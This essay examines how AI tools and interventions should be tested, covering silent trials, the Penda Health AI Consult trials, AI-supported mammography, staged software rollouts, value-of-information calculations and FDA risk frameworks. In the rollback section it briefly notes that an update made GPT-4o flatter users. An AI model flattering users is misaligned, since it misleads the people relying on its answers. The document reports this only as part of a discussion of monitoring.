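*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for finding infants whose swollen kidneys are obstructed. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients. The researchers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

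A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the system. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and a red one interrupts the clinician. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians and ran the same software silently for the other half. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts had made very little difference. After Penda fixed technical problems and coached the clinicians, the rate fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

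Live use also revealed a fault that earlier testing had missed. AI Consult slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, so its advice often arrived too late. A silent trial at full scale would probably have revealed this before anyone depended on the tool.

Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician in the silent group. The software had raised several red alerts, but they were hidden from the clinician. Korom and colleagues judged the death potentially preventable. A silent trial of a system that can detect emergencies therefore needs a rule for disclosing alerts to the treating team. For example, a doctor outside that team could read the most urgent ones.

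*Augmentation or erosion?* says that Latin American health systems usually import AI tools without evaluating them in their own clinics. Its search found no eligible study from the region.

The hospital group could run its own silent trial for four weeks. Each morning the model would list the patients due for a call and the questions to ask them. Nobody would phone, but a nurse would check whether each patient was still at home and whether the listed medicines were right.

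### A pilot that looks for harm

A small pilot can reveal common harms but says little about rare ones. If a call harms a patient with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 calls without harm, the upper 95% bound on the rate of harm is about 1%. The group discharges 220 patients a week, or about 11,400 a year, so calls that harmed as many as 114 patients a year could pass this pilot.

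Penda audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult. Its staff could score 99 of the outputs and rated none of them harmful. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as about 3%. In a later trial, doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the next version and rated 11 (1.1%) unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 somewhat so. Red alerts aren't typical outputs, so the two results don't conflict. But if 1.1% of the earlier version's outputs had been unsafe and inappropriate, a random sample of 99 would still have included none of those outputs about a third of the time.

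Pilots also need someone to look for harm that the intervention may have caused. If a patient with chest pain stayed at home after a nurse reassured them, that would be evidence against the calls. A readmission after a call isn't, because about 15% of the hospital group's patients will return whatever the nurses do.

### Rentosertib

New drugs go through a similar sequence. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the protein that the drug blocks and the molecule itself. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly measured the share of patients who had an adverse event, which was 71% on placebo and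 between 72% and 83% on the drug.

With 18 patients on each dose, the trial could easily have missed a serious side effect. Even one that affects 15% of patients would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in a group that size. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose and three of the 17 on placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be due to a real harm from the drug.

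The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, with a range, calculated roughly from those intervals, from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The highest dose was also the best of three, so its result probably overstates the true effect, because of the optimizer's curse.

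These results justify a larger trial, but not prescribing the drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase 3 trial in July, and *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the first patient received a dose on 9 September. Historically, a little over half of the drug programmes that entered phase 3 have got through it.

### How many patients a trial needs

A randomised trial needs enough patients to distinguish a real effect from chance. For two groups with outcome rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number in each is

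n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% when the calls do nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the calls have the predicted effect. With rates of 15% and 12%, variants of the formula give 2,030 to 2,040 patients in each arm, so the group should plan for about 2,040. At 220 discharges a week, it could enrol all 4,080 patients in 19 weeks and would have the last result 30 days later.

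The number of patients needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If the calls lowered the rate only to 13%, which is closer to the earlier rough calculation, the trial would need about 4,700 patients in each arm. The trial by Yiadom and colleagues had about 1,500, too few to reliably detect even the three-point fall.

Sometimes a trial has to randomize clinicians or whole clinics instead of patients, because clinicians might apply what they learned from AI Consult's alerts to their next patient, even with the tool switched off. Penda's records suggest that such learning happens. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it.

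But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. With m patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as it would if their outcomes were independent. For the same reason, ten similar checkers are worth fewer than ten independent ones. If the hospital group randomised by ward, with 100 patients in each and a correlation of only 0.01, it would need almost twice as many patients, or about 4,060 in each arm. It can avoid this increase by randomising individual patients, since a call to one person is unlikely to affect another.

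### Looking at the results early

People running a trial want to check the results before the end, so that they can stop if the intervention is harming patients or clearly helping them. Each look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. According to *Sequential Analysis*, testing at the 5% level at five equally spaced looks raises the overall false-positive rate to 14.2%, and 100 looks raise it to 37.4%. (Five separate trials would give 23%. The rate is lower here because each look includes the data from the previous ones.)

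The correction is to demand stronger evidence at each look. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-values below which a trial with five looks may declare a difference:

| Look | No correction | Pocock's rule | O'Brien and Fleming's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.58% | 2.28% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.58% | 4.17% |
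| Overall false-positive rate | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early. At the hospital group's first look, with about 400 patients in each arm, a difference of 5.5 percentage points would be enough to stop, compared with roughly 10 under O'Brien and Fleming's rule. The disadvantage is that Pocock's rule is stricter at the final look, where a result with a p-value of 3% would count as significant under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but not under Pocock's.

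The plan has to state how many times the results will be checked and when. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson, a statistician, with emphasising this. A group that checks whenever the figures seem promising can't know which correction to apply. Even with a correction, a trial that stops early for benefit tends to overstate the effect, because it stops when chance has made the results look especially good.

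An independent board can reasonably pause a trial on weaker evidence of harm than it would need to declare a benefit, because a mistaken pause usually does less damage than continuing to injure people.

### The AI Consult trials

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to Penda clinicians with and without AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with access to AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, chose the panel and employed several of the researchers.

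The study found no significant difference in how patients fared. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, but about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, to find out whether the tool helps patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. They saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing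 which group they were in, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which events counted. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial, but the trial had no rule for stopping early because of benefit.

The panel also read the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan and 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. But treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 others (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

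Public accounts of the trial can therefore seem contradictory. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, which make the tool look slightly worse. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

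The probable reason is that the two groups saw their patients in different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, the tool could help at every clinic and still look worse overall. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

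| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The adjusted analysis compares patients within the same clinic, so it would correctly favour the tool here. Agweyu and colleagues don't give this explanation, and they don't report each clinic's raw failure rates, which would confirm it.

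Randomisation should balance the groups on average, but with 103 clinicians spread over 16 clinics, chance can leave the groups very uneven at individual clinics. Penda avoided this in the 2025 study by giving the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. The hospital group could avoid it by randomising patients separately within each hospital.

The adjusted figure, from the trial's main analysis, is the better estimate. However, it depends on a statistical model with little data for each clinic, about 12 failures on average (196 across 16 clinics). The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not separate confirmations because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

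### Did better notes mislead?

A surrogate outcome is a quick or convenient measure used in place of the one that matters. The quality of the notes was a surrogate for patients' health, and it improved clearly in both studies, but patients' health didn't.

AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care. It prompts clinicians to fill gaps in what they have written, and by the end of the 2025 study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A reader may rate the fuller note higher even if both patients got the same treatment. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the notes, and it found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the doctors found 13% fewer. They suggest that the larger effect may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people, or in this case software, work to improve it. The doctors'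 ratings weren't very consistent either, with agreement on whether a treatment error had occurred at 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

More specific measures of care in the 2026 trial give some support to this explanation. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure didn't improve. But the fever comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real improvement.

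Another reason is that most patients in primary care recover anyway. Judging by the 2025 figures, doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients seen without it who answered the follow-up call felt better. Most of the errors evidently made no difference within eight days. The tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one error in 50 led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits, far too few for this trial to detect.

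The main outcome may also have been imperfect. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted. If patients who are denied an unnecessary antibiotic are more likely to come back, better prescribing could increase the number of recorded failures.

So the notes may have suggested a benefit that doesn't exist, or the benefit may be real but small. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more. The trial narrowly rules out a halving of the odds of failure, roughly the effect its designers planned to detect, but it doesn't rule out a 45% reduction or an 8% increase. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other, and the interval for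 their odds runs from a 70% reduction to nearly a doubling. The trial also can't show what happens after two weeks, in public or rural clinics, or with a newer model than GPT-4o.

Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team decided not to extend its own trial. Whether a tool that costs four cents per patient needs such a trial depends partly on cost.

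### AI-supported mammography

A Swedish trial of breast screening got closer to the outcome that matters by measuring several outcomes in turn. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or one in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two.

The researchers first checked safety. They had decided in advance that the AI-supported method must find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the method found 6.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,033 participants, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In the full trial, the AI-supported method found 6.4 per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.0.

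Finding more cancers is still a surrogate measure of benefit, since some of the extra ones might never have harmed anyone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

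This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just within that limit. This standard is sensible here because the new method saves radiologists so much time. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, though screening with AI did detect a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%). Under both methods, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

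None of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The case for AI-supported screening is still much stronger than that for AI Consult, because the screening improved detection in a randomised trial and the later outcome was consistent with that improvement.

### When a successful pilot fails at scale

A programme can work in a trial and fail when a different organisation runs it. In Kenya, an early trial found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, and the government decided to hire such teachers nationwide. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned schools to get a contract teacher through an international charity, to get one through the government, or to get none. Test scores rose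 significantly in the charity's schools but did not rise in the government's, although the contracts were identical.

Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The researchers point instead to political and bureaucratic opposition, which delayed the government's programme and led people to interpret the same contract terms differently. The original trial had correctly measured the effect of contract teachers under one kind of management, which the government then changed.

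AI Consult's results may also depend on management. In the first month of the 2025 study, when clinicians had training but no active coaching, treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 13% reduction came later, after Penda appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and began showing clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. Practice and technical fixes could also explain the improvement. Still, another network that bought only the software might get the smaller effect.

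The hospital group can test for this problem while it expands. If it has six hospitals, two could start the calls every three months, in random order. At each step, the group can compare the hospitals that have started with those still waiting, while the programme runs under the ordinary managers and budgets it will have permanently. Six hospitals are too few for a precise estimate, but they should be enough to show whether nurses in most of them have stopped phoning.

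### Staged software releases

Software companies routinely release new versions in stages. They might send a new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, while a monitoring program compares the new version's failures with the old one's. If the new version's failures exceed a preset limit, the program restores the old version without waiting for a person to decide, which is called automatic rollback.

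Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the old version fails on one in 1,000. The company sends 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day, to the new version and automatically rolls it back if more than 20 fail in a day. If the new version is as reliable as the old one, it will average 10 failures a day and trigger a false alarm about once in 600 days. If it fails three times as often, the company will roll it back on the first day 96% of the time, and the old version will still have handled 99% of requests.

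In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once instead of in stages, and by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many of the computers could no longer start normally and needed repair by hand.

Rollback also requires a measure that detects the right problem quickly. An automatic rule based on OpenAI's own evaluations, for example, would have let the update that made GPT-4o flatter users continue. The group can stop the phone calls in a day, but it needs 30 days to learn whether a patient has returned, so nurses would have called hundreds more people before a harmful effect appeared.

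### Monitoring after adoption

An intervention that worked in a trial can stop working when patients, staff or software change, and developers rarely plan well for this. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the approval documents for 692 devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study of how the device would perform after it went on sale.

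Staff reports can reveal some problems that don't show up in averages, and can lead to a fix long before there are enough deaths for a statistical comparison. During the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the first weeks, after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts weren't reliably visible at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

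For outcomes as common as readmission, the group needs statistics, and weekly figures vary too much to be much use. If the calls have lowered the rate to 12%, about 26 of each week's 220 patients will return on average, but anything from 17 to 36 would be normal. If the calls then stopped working and the rate went back to 15%, the average would rise only to 33, which is still within that range. Four weeks of data would usually be enough to raise suspicion, but a bad flu season could cause the same rise.

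To separate the two explanations, the group could continue to leave a random tenth of patients uncalled. Over a year that would be about 1,140 people, enough to measure the effect of the calls to within about 2.2 percentage points. If the calls prevent three readmissions per 100 patients, not calling those people would lead to about 34 more readmissions a year.

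## How much testing is enough?

A test is worth paying for if its result could change a decision and the expected improvement exceeds the cost. After the model's endorsement, the hospital group's phone calls had a 31% chance of working. Suppose they would gain the group £4 million if they work and lose it £2 million if they fail, counting harm to patients as well as nurses' pay. The expected result of adopting them untested, in millions of pounds, is

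0.31 × 4 − 0.69 × 2 = −0.14

so the group would do better to do nothing. If a £0.3 million trial could show for certain whether the calls work, the group would adopt them only if they do, and the expected result would be

0.31 × 4 − 0.3 = 0.94

The value of information is the expected result of deciding with the information minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Here it is £1.24 million minus zero, which is the most the group should pay for the trial. For a chance of success p, a gain G and a loss L, a decisive answer is worth

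pG − max(0, pG − (1 − p)L)

The trial is worth most when p = L/(G + L), here one third, where adopting the calls and doing nothing are equally good. At a price of £0.3 million, it pays for itself at any p between 7.5% and 85%. The 31% is a rough estimate, but the group should run the trial even if the true figure is 10% or 60%, since both are within that range.

Accurate information is useful only if it could change the decision. Approval from an independent reviewer as good as the model would raise the 31% to 64%, and rejection would lower it to 10%. The decisive trial is worthwhile at either figure, so the review would help a group that can run the trial only if the reviewer also found a fault the group could fix. If the trial cost £0.5 million, the review would be useful because the group would skip the trial after a rejection.

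### When the trial stops paying

Real trials take time and can give wrong results. Suppose the £4 million gain comes as £1 million a year for four years, and any gain missed while waiting is lost. The trial needs 19 weeks to enrol patients and 30 more days for the last results, so if the calls work, waiting costs about £0.45 million. This is a slight overestimate, because half of the trial's patients get the calls. A trial with 80% power also fails to detect a fifth of the programmes that work, and gives a false positive for about 2.5% of those that do nothing.

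The table gives the expected result in millions of pounds.

| Situation | Adopt at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, decisive trial | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Trial causes delay | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| Trial causes delay and makes errors | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| The same, but the group can stop the calls after a year | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| The same delay and errors, no early stopping, 64% chance of success | 1.84 | 1.50 |

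In the first three rows, the alternative to a trial is doing nothing, so delay matters little. A decisive trial would be worthwhile unless the delay removed about three quarters of the benefit. Delay matters much more when the group would otherwise adopt the calls at once. At a 64% chance of success, even a decisive trial is not worth running if the delay lasts more than about eight months, which would cost about £0.66 million.

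The fourth row assumes that a failing programme loses £0.5 million a year, and that the group monitors the calls by leaving a random tenth of patients uncalled. It also assumes that this comparison has the same error rates after a year as the trial. The group is still running a test, but most patients get the calls during it. Without the uncalled patients for comparison, the right to stop would be worth much less, because the group would not know when to stop.

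### Decisions that can't be undone or that others copy

Suppose the group is also considering closing a rehabilitation ward and selling the building. It puts the chance of gaining £4 million at 60% and of losing £4 million at 40%, an expected gain of £0.8 million. If waiting a year would reduce the gain by £0.5 million but reveal which outcome to expect, the group could close the ward only if it expected a gain. The expected gain from waiting would then be 0.6 × £3.5 million, or £2.1 million, so the group should wait, even though closing the ward now looks profitable.

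If the group could instead reopen the ward after losing only £0.5 million, closing it now would be worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.5, or £2.2 million, slightly more than waiting. When a decision is irreversible, a simple expected value therefore leaves out the loss of the chance to act on what people learn later.

Averages are also misleading when a loss could prevent any further attempts. An organisation that takes a 1% risk of bankruptcy 100 times has a 37% chance of surviving, even if each decision has a positive expected value.

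Testing a programme is more valuable when other organisations will copy it, but the test may not cost any more. If the programme has a 90% chance of success, a decisive trial result is worth £0.2 million to one hospital group, which is less than the trial costs. If 50 similar groups would follow its example, the result is worth £10 million to them collectively. No single group has a reason to pay for the trial, so a health service or research funder may have to fund it. Language models make this problem more likely because the same model can give thousands of organisations the same bad advice. If they all act on it at once, there may also be no organisations left to serve as a comparison group.

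### Too much caution also costs lives

Doctors can often identify the patients a treatment injures. Delaying a good treatment can also cause deaths, but it is much harder to identify the people who would have lived if it had arrived sooner.

Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is a well-documented example. In a 1992 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled the trials of the drug for heart attacks in order of completion. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients together showed a significant reduction in deaths (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). Researchers then enrolled another 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, which hardly changed the estimate.

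The largest of those later trials, ISIS-2, found that 9.2% of patients given streptokinase died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 12.0% of those given a placebo. If half of the 34,542 patients went without the drug, that difference implies nearly 500 avoidable deaths in the trials. Many more patients outside the trials went without it.

It is easier to see in hindsight that the 1973 evidence was sufficient. Recalculating the pooled result after every trial raises the false-positive rate, just as repeatedly checking a single trial's results does, and small trials can mislead. In 1991, pooled results from seven small trials suggested that magnesium roughly halved deaths after a heart attack. ISIS-4, a trial with more than 58,000 patients, then found no benefit. Acting on the first significant pooled result would have saved lives with streptokinase but wasted effort on magnesium.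 Still, before each new streptokinase trial, someone should have asked what result could change the decision and how many patients would die during the wait.

### The case for trusting a track record

Further testing can be wasteful when a system has a long record of success. If 98% of comparable proposals work and each failure costs £2 million, a decisive test of the next one is worth only £40,000 (0.02 × £2 million). Testing 1,000 such proposals at £0.3 million each would cost £300 million and prevent 20 failures costing £40 million in total. Human review is cheaper, but reviewers who can't tell when the system is wrong may make its results worse.

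This case for testing less doesn't require anyone to understand how the system works. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends a philosophical version of it for computer simulations. A simulation can involve far more steps than any person could check, which seems to leave scientists with no justification for believing the result. The paper answers with computational reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

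Goldman's original theory requires only that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek also want scientists to have reasons for thinking so, and list four sources of them:

- verification and validation
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

As an example of agreement, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that agreed closely on its timing, although one predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be affected. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so an error in those conditions could have made both wrong.

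Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms in general. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept much of the theory but object that it never specifies how much reliability is enough. They argue that the required reliability should rise with the stakes. For example, your memory that your bank opens on Saturdays may be enough when a mistake would mean a small fine, but you should check the opening hours when a mistake would be disastrous.

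Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect what you should do, not what you know. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing an intervention. Adopting the calls breaks even at a 33% chance of success if the possible loss is £2 million, and at 90% if it is £36 million. Deciding whether to skip an available test requires a separate calculation.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability is a property of the system and its user together. In their example, a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the robot's limits will look again, so whether the label leads to reliable beliefs can depend on who reads it. Most users can't assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, with access to the main design choices and known problems.

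### Can an AI system be an authority?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model can be an epistemic authority, roughly a source whose superior knowledge gives others reason to defer to it. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues that a model can't be one if it is unable to take responsibility or be held accountable. Philosophers use "bullshit" to mean statements made without regard for whether they are true. Mizrahi was criticising an earlier article by Rico Hauswald, who replied with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective.

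People can sensibly rely on a barometer even though it can't be held accountable for its readings. Accountability still matters because somebody has to record errors, correct them and compensate the people they hurt. A hospital or a software company can do that even if an AI model can't.

Even a real authority's opinion needn't replace a person's own evidence. One view is that people should weigh that opinion along with everything else they know, and another is that they should set aside their own reasons and defer to it. The first seems safer for the hospital group. If a nurse knows that many of one ward's patients have no telephone, that is a good reason to doubt the answer of a model that lacks this information, whatever the model's record.

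### Which past problems are similar?

A track record helps only if the past problems resemble the new one. Suppose the hospital group has checked 200 of a model's earlier recommendations:

| Kind of recommendation | Number | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Staffing plans | 40 | 31 | 78% |
| Programmes to improve patients' health | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

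If the overall rate of 90% applies, the group should adopt the phone calls without a trial, even a decisive one costing £0.3 million. But if the 20% rate for health programmes applies, it shouldn't adopt them untested, and that trial would be well worth its cost. Health programmes are the more relevant class, but there are only ten cases, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The narrowest class, this programme in these hospitals, has no cases.

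Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any answer belongs to many classes, and a process can be reliable for one class and unreliable for another. Durán and Formanek acknowledge part of the difficulty when they warn that a method with a history of success in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one. Their theory doesn't determine how different two fields must be before success in one stops being evidence of reliability in the other.

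There is no formula for choosing the class, but some differences clearly matter, such as whether the answer is a forecast or a causal claim and whether it can be checked exactly. A record also loses some of its value when the developer replaces the model or the hospital's patients change. The group should choose the class before it sees the success rates, because otherwise it can pick the one that supports the decision it already prefers.

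These limits weaken the case for testing less in the fields where people would most like to test less. A model can quickly build up a long record of software repairs, but a group that wants to trust its advice on health programmes has to pay for many trials first.

### Rules that scale checking to risk

Regulators can't calculate a value of information for every decision, so some use risk categories. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes this for AI models that supply evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not for models used in drug discovery. Like the FDA's guidance on simulations of medical devices, it bases a model's risk on the model's influence (how much the answer depends on it compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. Riskier models need stricter performance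 standards and more documentation.

In one of the draft's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. If 2% of participants would have the reaction and the model detected 95% of them, then for every 1,000 participants it would still send home one who needed hospital care.

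In the other example, a model checks the amount of liquid in every vial of an injectable drug. The wrong amount could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the overall risk medium. The sample is more likely to miss a fault that affects few vials. If 20% of the vials in a batch are underfilled, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include one, but if only 1% are, it will miss them all about 60% of the time.

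The hospital group can use the same idea. The model's influence is high if the group adopts the calls because the model recommends them, and low if the group decides based on a randomised trial. With a trial, it has much less reason to investigate how the model reached its answer. The FDA's two ratings don't include the downsides of delay, so they can show where an error would be dangerous but not when further checking is no longer worthwhile.

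The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page and a Drug Discovery News timeline, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departure of the FDA's commissioner and other senior officials had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Other work has continued. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes ten principles that the American and European regulators issued in January, including a risk-based approach. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the FDA's drug centre added to its plans guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical studies.

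The FDA has also relaxed its oversight of some low-risk tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. This follows the same logic, since a clinician's review should reduce the software's influence. But that works only if clinicians notice the software's errors, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms often didn't.

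Aviation has scaled its checks to risk for decades. DO-178C, a standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, requires developers to meet more objectives the more a failure could harm the aircraft. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

| Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
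| Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 26 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The standard has only nine more objectives for "catastrophic" failures than for "major" ones, but six times as many objectives need an independent check. The standard is harder to apply to learned systems because it calls for tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and a neural network usually has no separate piece of code for each requirement.
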